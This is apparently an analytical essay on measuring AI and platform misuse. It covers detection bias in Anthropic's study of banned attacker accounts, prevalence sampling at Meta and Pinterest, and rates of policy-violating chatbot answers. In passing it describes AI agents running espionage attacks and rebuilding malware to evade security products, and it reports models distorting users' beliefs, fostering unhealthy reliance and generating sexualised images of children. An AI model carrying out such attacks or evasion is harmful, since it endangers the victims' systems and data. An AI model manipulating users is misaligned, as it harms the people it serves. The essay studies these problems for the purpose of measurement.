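| What changes | Low-risk attackers (detected) | Higher-risk attackers (detected) | Higher-risk share of those detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 1,000 (200) | 500 (100) | 33% |
| Detection of higher-risk attackers rises to 51% | 1,000 (200) | 500 (255) | 56% |
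| Detection of low-risk attackers falls to 8% | 1,000 (80) | 500 (100) | 56% |
| Higher-risk attackers increase to 1,275 | 1,000 (200) | 1,275 (255) | 56% |
| Higher-risk attackers increase to 800 and detection of them rises to 32% | 1,000 (200) | 800 (256) | 56% |

The third row could describe a team that has stopped spending time on minor cases. In the last row, attackers have become more dangerous, but the real increase is much smaller than the observed one.

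The general rule is

observed ratio = (H / L) × (d_H / d_L)

where H and L are the true numbers of higher-risk and low-risk attackers, and d_H and d_L are the shares of each group that end up in the data. A share of 33.5% is a ratio of about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one, and 56.1% is a ratio of 1.28. The ratio rose 2.5-fold. Any combination of real change and relative detection that multiplies to 2.5 fits the data equally well.

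In this study, "detection" means that Anthropic noticed an account, banned it and learned enough about it to map its techniques. A change in any of these steps that made higher-risk accounts more likely to enter the sample would raise their share of it.

A 2.5-fold change within a year is large but possible. In November 2025, early in the second half of the study period, Anthropic exposed an espionage campaign carried out mostly by Claude Code, its programming agent. A team that has just found one such campaign will probably search for others. Guru and colleagues also report that Anthropic has since used the study's findings to update its classifiers so that they catch the highest-risk attackers. That update alone should raise the higher-risk share if Anthropic repeats the study.

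Random variation can't plausibly explain the observed difference of 22.6 percentage points. If about half of the accounts fell in each period, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points. But a large sample doesn't prevent bias from a change in how accounts enter it.

The scores might also have risen without any change in what attackers did. They draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a better classifier could give the same behaviour a higher score. Because the score is a sum, a more thorough investigation may add points by finding evidence of a victim. And if a newer model gives more useful help with the same request, the points for the model's contribution could rise. That last change would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the model rather than the attackers.

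### Evidence for a real change

Guru and colleagues' best argument is that attackers' techniques also shifted. Account discovery (looking for valid user accounts inside a compromised system) rose 8.9%, and automated data theft rose 6.2%. Phishing fell 8.6%, and the development of malware and other tools fell 12%. The researchers also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers use Claude inside networks they had broken into, work once limited to a much smaller group.

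Better detection of higher-risk attackers could also produce some of this. Suppose 20% of low-risk and 50% of higher-risk accounts use account discovery, and neither figure changes. If the higher-risk share of the sample rises from 33% to 56%, the share of all accounts using account discovery rises from 30% to 37%. The observation about less skilled attackers is harder to explain this way, because detecting more experts alone wouldn't produce it. Numbers for each skill level and half-year would make that observation stronger still.

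The median number of techniques recorded per account was 16 in both halves. If investigators had gathered more detail in the second half, they should have recorded more techniques per account, so this counts against the idea that fuller case files pushed up the risk scores. It doesn't rule out selective detection, because the number of techniques is only weakly related to the risk score.

Guru and colleagues call the shift in techniques "subtle" and report that the most common ones hardly changed, but the share of higher-risk accounts rose by 22.6 percentage points. Perhaps many accounts had scores just below the medium-risk threshold, and a small change moved them over it. Otherwise, most of the rise must have come from parts of the score other than techniques.

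Anthropic could settle much of this with data it probably has. As with total bans, it could check how many of the later accounts its old classifiers would have caught. It could also publish what prompted each investigation. Outside tips don't depend on Anthropic's own detectors, so if the higher-risk share also rose among accounts found through tips, better classifiers would be a poor explanation for the increase. However, the companies sending the tips may also have become better at detecting misuse.

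It would also help to know how many accounts the researchers left out of each half-year for lack of detail. Having people rescore a mixed sample from both halves without knowing the dates would show whether the scoring standard had drifted. Breaking the results down by model version would help separate the effect of more dangerous attackers from that of more capable models.

### Old methods and autonomous attacks

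For years OpenAI's main finding was that attackers added AI to their existing methods. In May 2024, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that the propagandists the company had caught were mixing AI-generated and human work, and that AI didn't solve their main problem of getting people to see the material. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.

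One month later, Anthropic described the autonomous espionage campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had begun working this way, and that AI had carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations it described. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. One affiliate of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

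Attackers can't have changed that much between October and November 2025. The two companies were looking at different products and people. In one of OpenAI's October cases, a malware developer had ChatGPT write pieces of code but didn't use it to run anything. Claude Code can run commands itself, and 80% of the attackers in the study of 832 accounts used it.

The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI was writing about whether the methods were new and Anthropic about who carried them out. The 2025 espionage campaign relied on ordinary open-source hacking tools and used 30 known techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. An agent can also use old methods, and the danger comes from how fast it works and how few people it needs.

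Models can now complete long chains of tasks that earlier ones couldn't. The 2026 cases prove that some attackers have changed too, but how many is unknown. We can't tell from Anthropic's September report, because a publisher that selects cases for novelty will select autonomous attacks while they are new. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of recorded actions among the 832 accounts, which Anthropic selected for detail rather than novelty. Guru and colleagues found that attackers used Claude mainly in the early stages and that this pattern stayed stable throughout the year. Part of the contrast between the September cases and the 832 accounts may be real, since the September cases run five months later.

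Influence operations have changed less. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that in October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian front organisation in Latin America and rated the operation Category 5 for its reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians produced much of the organisation's published research.

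## Measuring prevalence by random sampling, as social platforms do

To estimate the violations that enforcement counts leave out, social media companies draw a random sample of what users saw. People or an AI model check each item against the rules, and the company calculates the share that broke them. If 12 of 10,000 sampled views showed forbidden content, the estimated prevalence is 0.12%.

Facebook first published such estimates in 2018, and a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that every major internet service should do the same. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. When YouTube introduced the measure in April 2021, it put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18%. Snap publishes a rate of the same name for Snapchat.

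The choice of denominator matters a great deal. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe a system built at Facebook that estimates the share of *items*, such as posts and profiles, that break a rule after software has removed the obvious cases. The prevalence figures that Facebook publishes for most kinds of content are shares of *views*. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts with 100,000 views between them, and ten of the posts break a rule. Prevalence by items is 1%. If each of the ten posts had one view, prevalence by views is 0.01%, but if one of them went viral and drew 5,000 views, it is about 5%. (For a chatbot, the natural unit would be a conversation or an account.)

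Prevalence by views measures how much forbidden material people saw. It is a poor measure of how much people tried to post, because material the platform removes before anyone sees it doesn't count toward prevalence. A better filter therefore raises the enforcement count and lowers prevalence, even if people post the same things as before. For example, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

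### How many labels it takes

Violations are rare, so the sample has to be large. For a simple random sample of n views, the 95% margin of error is

h ≈ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

where θ is the prevalence. To get a margin of one tenth of the estimate, set h to 0.1θ and solve for n:

n ≈ 1.96² × (1 − θ) / (0.1² × θ)

At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would have to judge about 384,000 sampled items. At 30 seconds each, that is 3,200 hours of work for one estimate under one policy.

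| True prevalence | Labels for a margin of one tenth | Labels for a margin of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 384,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.8 million | 154,000 |

In each row, the reviewers need to find about 384 violations for the narrower margin and about 15 for the wider one, and they spend the rest of their time on harmless material. Comparing two periods is harder still because, if each estimate has a margin of 10%, the difference between them has a margin of about 14%. An apparent rise of 10% could easily be chance.

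Facebook had far fewer labels than this. Torabi and colleagues report roughly 1,000 a day for each policy, and prevalence for some policies was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. At one in 10,000, a simple random sample of 1,000 items would contain no violations on nine days out of ten. Facebook sampled likely violations more often to improve the odds of finding one, but some days' samples still contained none.

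The researchers therefore pooled up to 30 days of labels, since a longer window would have smoothed out sudden rises. They sorted content into a few groups by classifier score, estimated the share of violations in each group, and weighted each estimate by the group's share of all content. For the rarest violations, Facebook gave regulators an upper bound instead of a best estimate, with a 97.5% probability that prevalence was below it.

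A published upper bound on prevalence can fall even if nothing on the platform changes. If reviewers find no violations in a simple random sample of 1,000 items, the bound is about 0.37%. If they find none in 30,000, it is about 0.012%. An outsider who mistook these bounds for measured prevalence would see a thirtyfold improvement, even though the company had only labelled more items.

### Pinterest's system

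*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how to measure prevalence cheaply by random sampling. It describes a system that Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has run daily for over a year.

Pinterest starts with all the pins (images or videos) that anyone saw on a given day. For pin j, C_j is the number of views and Y_j is 1 if the pin breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Prevalence by views is then

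θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

Pinterest knows every C_j from its logs, but it would have to label tens of millions of pins to know every Y_j. In typical setups, it labels 10,000 to 100,000 pins a day per policy and chooses them so that violations turn up more often than in a simple random sample.

To do so it borrows the risk score s_j that its enforcement models have already given each pin. Each pin gets a sampling weight:

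w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk influence the choice. Pinterest sets both to 1, so a pin with twice the views is twice as likely to enter the sample, and so, roughly, is a pin with twice the risk score. The small number ε keeps every pin in the running, however harmless it looks. New pins without a score get the day's median. The probability of choosing pin j in any one draw is its share of the total weight:

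p_j = w_j / Σ w_k

A sample chosen this way contains far too many violations to be representative. Pinterest corrects for that by dividing each result by the probability of drawing it:

θ̂ = Σ (C_i Y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i)

The sums now include only the sampled pins, and pins that were less likely to be sampled get more weight. An innocent-looking pin that was unlikely to be sampled therefore counts for much more than a risky pin that was very likely to be sampled.

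Suppose, for example, that high-risk pins receive 1% of all views, and the weights make them 99 times as likely per view to enter the sample. Of 10,000 labels, 5,000 then go to high-risk pins and 5,000 to the rest. Reviewers find 400 violations in the high-risk half and one in the other half, so violations make up about 4% of the sample. Weighting each half's violation rate by its share of all views gives 1% × 8% = 0.08% for high-risk pins and 99% × 0.02% ≈ 0.02% for the rest, for a prevalence of about 0.1%. A simple random sample of the same size would have found about ten violations instead of 401.

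The margin of error shrinks only from about 0.06 to 0.04 percentage points, even though the sample contains 40 times as many violations. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the single violation in the low-risk half. Finding a second one there by chance would have raised the estimate by a fifth.

This is also why the enforcement models can't bias the result. If they fail to recognise a new kind of violation, they give it a low score, so few examples enter the sample, but each one is weighted heavily. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much worse at separating violations from pins that broke no rules. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. A company that loosens its enforcement thresholds would therefore still get a comparable estimate of what people saw.

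Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimates less precise. With γ at 4, a fifth of the simulated sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, because a few pins that were unlikely to be sampled had very large weights and dominated each estimate.

For the interval itself, Pinterest calculates how far each draw departs from what the estimate would predict:

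e_i = (C_i Y_i − θ̂ C_i) / p_i

With m draws, the 95% confidence interval is θ̂ ± 1.96√V, where

V ≈ Σ (e_i − ē)² / [m(m − 1) X̂²]

Here ē is the average of the e_i, and X̂ is the total number of views estimated from the sample. A comparison of two weeks can detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the three policy areas Pinterest describes. These figures are a best case because they assume that errors on different days are independent.

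At Pinterest, a language model labels each sampled pin. It receives the pin, a description of the policy and instructions that experts have reviewed, and returns a verdict with a short reason. Before relying on the model for a new policy, Pinterest compares its results with majority votes of three human reviewers and with a test set that policy experts labelled. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample. Labelling this way costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

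The choice of model still makes a large difference. In one policy area, the share of real violations found was 14 percentage points lower for the worst single model than for a human reviewer, and 4 points higher for the best. If the human reviewer finds 85%, switching from the worst model to the best would raise the number of violations found by a quarter, even if the actual number stayed the same. A majority vote of three models was 5 points below the human reviewer.

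The public knows how Pinterest measures the prevalence of sensitive violations, but Pinterest keeps the results confidential.

### Correcting for wrong labels

As in Amazon's scan of its training data, even small error rates matter when violations are rare. If the labeller finds a share r of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of innocent views, the measured prevalence is

θ_L = rθ + f(1 − θ)

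Take a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The measured value is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%

That is nearly double the truth, but a company that samples at random can measure its error rates and remove their effect. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

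θ = (θ_L − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives back 0.1%. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for estimating prevalence from bans, but here r and f describe how someone labels a known random sample, so a company can check them by having experts relabel part of it.

The correction requires an accurate estimate of f. If the company estimates f at 0.05% when it is really 0.1%, it gets a prevalence of 0.16%. An estimate of 0.15% gives 0.04%, and an estimate of 0.2% gives a negative prevalence. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 expert labels of innocent items, so the company again needs a very large sample. Pinterest normally leaves its figures uncorrected and applies the formula only when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

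Uncorrected labelling errors can also make a change in prevalence look smaller than it is. If true prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and the labeller's error rates stay the same, measured prevalence rises by only 47%, from 0.19% to 0.28%.

### When counts and prevalence diverge

Pinterest found that prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Facebook's figures for fake accounts show a similar gap between prevalence and enforcement. Meta took action against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a rise of 59% (Meta, 2026). Its estimate of the share of fake accounts among daily users rose from 4% to 5%. Because Meta rounds to whole percentages, the real increase in that share could be anywhere from zero to 57%.

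The two numbers cover mostly different accounts. If Facebook has about 2 billion daily users, 5% is 100 million accounts, so Meta acted on eleven times as many fakes in one quarter as were active on an average day. A large part of the 1.1 billion must have existed only briefly. Facebook removed more than 3 billion fake accounts in the six months to March 2019 and blamed the increase on automated attacks that create many accounts at once. Such attacks raise the enforcement count but hardly affect the proportion of fakes among the accounts users encounter.

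Although the estimated share climbs steadily, the estimates can't show whether fake accounts became more common over the whole of 2025. Social Media Today gives 3% for the first quarter and 4% for the second, but the 3% refers to monthly users and the figures for late 2025 refer to daily ones. A fake account that is active once a month counts fully in a monthly total and hardly at all in a daily one.

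### Meta's cut in enforcement

In January 2025 Meta loosened its speech rules and switched off many of the automated systems that scanned for hate, harassment and threats, planning to rely more on user reports. Meta argued that it had been removing too much legitimate speech. The change was close to a natural experiment for measurement, because enforcement fell sharply within a few months for reasons unrelated to users' behavior.

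Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before it reduced content moderation to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by half, while prevalence was "largely unchanged for most problem areas". Using removals to measure abuse would therefore have suggested, contrary to Meta's report, that abuse had halved.

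People may have seen more abuse when Meta stopped removing 17.8 million items, because many of those items were probably real violations, at least under the old rules. If all of them had been innocent, more than half of Meta's earlier automatic removals would have been wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrong removals at only about one in ten, though that figure is from after the reforms.

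Leaving up another 17.8 million violating items could still barely change the prevalence figures. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of items per quarter, so at least 400 billion in six months. If the additional violations drew as many views as other items, they would raise the violating share by less than 0.005 percentage points, and Meta publishes prevalence in steps of 0.01 points. Its finding of stable prevalence is therefore compatible with millions of additional violations, as long as few of them spread widely.

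Prevalence also rose in some cases. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes. Prevalence rose again the next quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that rise only to those efforts.

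### Threats against members of Congress

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that often criticises social media companies, published a study that seems to contradict Meta. CCDH collected nearly 8 million comments from the Facebook pages of 100 members of the House of Representatives, covering the six months before and the six months after the change. It then used AI models to find comments that broke Meta's current rules. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

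The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by it changes the picture considerably.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Rise in number | Before, per million comments | After, per million comments | Rise in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | × 4.2 | 820 | 1,360 | × 1.7 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | × 4.3 | 3,140 | 5,360 | × 1.7 |
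| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | × 2.5 | 7,140 | 7,130 | × 1.0 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | × 3.3 | 10,900 | 13,900 | × 1.3 |

Bullying grew exactly in line with the number of comments. Threats and hate grew faster, rising by about two thirds per comment. The raw numbers also matter, because more harmless comments don't make a lawmaker who receives four times as many threats any safer. Meta may have caused some of the increase in comments when it started recommending political content to users again as part of the same reform.

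Labelling errors may have made the measured rise in threats too small. Ynet reports that the AI models were about 79% accurate. If that means 21% of the flagged comments were innocent, and the models made such mistakes at the same rate per comment throughout, then the rate of real threats per comment nearly doubled, while the rate of flagged comments rose by two thirds. The errors could exaggerate the increase only if they became more common, for instance because people started to use more violent figures of speech that the models mislabelled as threats.

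According to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, the CCDH researchers picked the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats with the most followers. A change in the treatment of political abuse should show up most clearly on their pages, but those pages are very different from an average Facebook feed, which limits what one can conclude. The 54,000 additional abusive comments would barely change the prevalence of abuse among hundreds of billions of items. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, and that could be true even if every number in the CCDH study is right.

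The timing of the change is a bigger weakness, because Meta loosened its rules in the same month that Donald Trump returned to the White House. The CCDH study had no comparison group, such as comments to the same politicians on a platform whose rules stayed the same. A later CCDH study suggests how much politics alone might increase abuse. Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* reports that threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates rose fivefold on X before the November 2026 midterm elections. X had cut back its moderation years earlier, so a new cut is not the obvious explanation.

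An earlier study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, has the same difficulty. The ADL used a classifier to look for antisemitism in 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. According to JNS, the average rose from 6.5 antisemitic comments a day before 4 February 2025 to 29.9 a day afterwards, an increase of 360% (JNS gives it as 500%). The rise began about a month after Meta's announcement. But Trump proposed on 4 February that the United States take over Gaza, which may have brought more antisemitic comments whatever Meta's rules were.

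The researchers also could collect only comments that were still online. Suppose Meta used to remove 60% of violent threats and now removes 20%. The share that stays up then doubles from 40% to 80%, even if people write no more threats than before. A plausible drop in removals could therefore produce a rise of two thirds per comment by itself. That rise would still be an effect of Meta's decision, and the one most people care about. Many of the examples in the report disappeared from Facebook hours before it came out, which suggests that Meta agreed they broke its rules.

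The cut likely left more threats and hate on politicians' pages, though it probably didn't quadruple them by itself. Meta's average over all views was too coarse to detect such a change. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing prevalence for comments on political pages, since a sample like Pinterest's can give separate estimates for any part of the platform that has enough labels.

### Breaks in a prevalence series

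Random sampling removes the influence of detection software, but the result still depends on who labels the sample and which rules they follow. Facebook's published figures for violent and graphic content illustrate this problem.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and fewer enforcement mistakes |
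| Q2 2025 | Higher than in Q1 | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure tripled in a year and a half, while Meta's summaries kept describing prevalence as consistent in most areas. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase came from more violent content, how much from weaker enforcement and how much from reviewers learning to recognise more violations. The rise in early 2025 is the easiest to interpret, because Meta didn't attribute any of it to measurement.

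Retraining reviewers has repeatedly changed the prevalence figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in violent content on Facebook to training that made labels more accurate. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes as an apparent increase caused by changes in training and review. This explanation is plausible, since reviewers trained to spot more violations will find more. But in these reports Meta attributes only increases to measurement, and attributes decreases to its own enforcement. Readers would need old and new labels for the same sample to check either explanation.

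Meta's data probably already contain the next break. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, nudity on Facebook fell by about 30%. Meta attributes the fall to better enforcement, but if a language model also replaced human reviewers in the measurement, some of the fall could come from the model flagging less than the reviewers did. Pinterest's tests show that models differ enough to cause this.

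Loosening the rules lowers measured prevalence, because Meta counts only content that violates its own current policies. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, made this point about the January 2025 reform and argued that even small increases afterwards might conceal larger ones. Suppose 0.06% of views show hateful content and the company then permits a third of it. Prevalence falls to 0.04% although users see the same posts. If the published figure instead stays at 0.06%, views of the content that is still forbidden must have risen by half, even though the figure shows no change.

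The CCDH comparison avoids this problem because the researchers applied Meta's current rules to both periods. A company can do the same with its own samples. Pinterest stores each day's sample with its weights and labels, tracks policy versions, and periodically relabels old samples so the series stays comparable. Meta could likewise have human reviewers and the AI model label the same few months of content and publish both results.

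## Sampling conversations with AI systems

AI providers could copy much of Pinterest's method. They hold logs of many users' conversations, and their models can label a random sample cheaply. In 2024, using Anthropic's in-house tool Clio to analyse 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But the estimates OpenAI and Anthropic have published so far mostly concern users' mental health or their models' behaviour, and none is a regular series on deliberate misuse.

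### Published estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users, and of messages, with possible signs of three problems.

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI didn't publish a sample size or a margin of error, and it warned that the estimates might change significantly as its definitions and methods improved. It also accepted some false positives to catch more of the real cases. OpenAI's chief executive put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, as Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted, so 0.07% is 560,000 people. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 5,000, 160,000 of those people would be mistakes.

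*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to estimate how often Claude might lead people into false beliefs or take over their moral judgements and personal decisions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. It found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), users seemed to have actually adopted a distorted view.

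That narrow interval accounts only for random sampling error. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but this standard counts a "severe" rating as agreement when the human chose "moderate". Suppose moderate cases are ten times as common as severe ones and the model rates one in twenty moderate cases as severe. The severe count would then be about 50% too high, a much larger error than the interval allows for.

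The study also can't serve as an estimate of misuse, because the screening step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. It does show how the mix of uses can change the overall rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if nothing changed for anyone else.

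Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without reading them, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented in *Clio* (2024). A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model names and describes each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics.

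The size of a Clio group is still a poor estimate of how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers against using it that way. The instructions for naming groups favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, and Claude will name a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence by sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

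The closest counterpart to YouTube's violative view rate comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a new model would behave by having it answer real conversations from when its predecessor was in use, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To check the predictions, they measured how many of every 100,000 real ChatGPT answers broke the content rules. They sampled about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each of three earlier models, and a GPT-5 model graded the last answer in each conversation.

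| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |

Williams and colleagues give standard errors that reflect the size of each sample. The 95% margin of error for the 15.9 in the last column is about ±3. They note that the graders may be imperfect. They also found that rates typically varied more during one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, so a few weeks of data are weak evidence of a trend.

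OpenAI's October 2025 estimates and the study both report a rate for "emotional reliance", but they measure different things, so the later figure is not an update of the earlier one. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000, showed signs that users were attached to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues counted answers in which ChatGPT encouraged an unhealthy attachment, and report 32.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

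Outsiders have been able to estimate one kind of harmful use because the evidence was public. Around New Year 2026, Grok was posting images on X at users' request. The New York Times (2026) reported that the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of these images from an eleven-day period. With AI assistance, the group classified about 65% as sexualised and identified 101 sexualised images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the total at 4.6 million images. Applying the sample's proportions to that total gives about 3 million sexualised images, including roughly 23,000 of children. Sampling error alone gives the 23,000 a margin of about 4,500 either way. Some of the sexualised images of adults may not have broken xAI's rules, so the 65% isn't quite a misuse rate.

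### Message, conversation, account or operation

A provider can count how many times people view a social media post, but a private conversation has no audience, and any harm happens outside it. One chat may produce a phishing email that a fraudster sends to a million people, while another may produce one that nobody sends. The provider therefore has to choose what to count, and that choice can greatly change the result.

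A hypothetical service has 10 million active accounts, 100 million conversations and a billion messages a week. In one week, a single fraud ring runs 10,000 accounts, each with 100 conversations of two messages. In another week, the ring is gone, but 10,000 unconnected people each send one forbidden request. In the table, an "operator" is a person or group, however many accounts they have.

| Share of all | Week with the fraud ring | Week with 10,000 separate people |
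|---|---|---|
| Messages | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Conversations | 1% | 0.01% |
| Accounts | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Operators | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

The ring makes up one conversation in a hundred and one operator in about ten million. The share of accounts doesn't distinguish the two weeks, although the first calls for a fraud investigation and the second perhaps for a better warning message. I think a provider should publish at least the shares of conversations and accounts, since either alone can mislead. Anthropic reports operations in its case studies, but without a denominator.

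The share of users also depends on the time window. OpenAI's weekly figure counts a user once, however many of their messages show signs of a crisis. If different people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, the monthly share could approach 0.28%, but if they were always the same people, it would stay near 0.07%. In the row on suicide, OpenAI counted users only for explicit signs but counted messages for implicit signs too, so the gap between 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages reflects both the unit and the criteria.

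### What a sampled conversation leaves out

A security tester and a thief can ask the same question about a flaw in a web server, so a flagged conversation may not be misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, after discovering the gap in its filters, had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message the contractors had sent for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but about 95% came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

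Anthropic could sort these transcripts because it knew who had written most of them and why, which it rarely knows about public users. A measured rate of "cyber misuse" could therefore double because security firms adopted the product, even if the number of criminals stayed the same.

Some abuse breaks no rule in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but the coordination violated Anthropic's policy. A labeller who saw one conversation at a time would have counted no violations. Clio found the network by grouping similar conversations, but this only works if the sample includes enough of the network's conversations. If a provider samples one conversation in 1,000, the sample will include about ten conversations from an operation that has 10,000, and usually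 none from an operation that has 100. If an operator splits a task among several companies' models, no company's sample will contain all of it.

Williams and colleagues grade ChatGPT's answers, so their rates exclude criminal requests that it refused. Help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 per 100,000 answers under GPT-5.2 to 15.9 under GPT-5.4. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's time, the rate was also 15.9. The new model's behaviour can therefore account for the whole fall, without any change in how often people asked for help with violence.

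However, GPT-5.4 produced 25.1 hateful answers per 100,000 on the old conversations and 39.0 with its own users. The gap may come from a change in what people asked or from flaws in the simulation, which caused most of the study's largest errors. To track changes in how people use its models, a provider could have the same model answer a sample of conversations from every month. It could also label the requests themselves, but people may rephrase a refused request and try again, so a stricter model could raise the number of forbidden requests.

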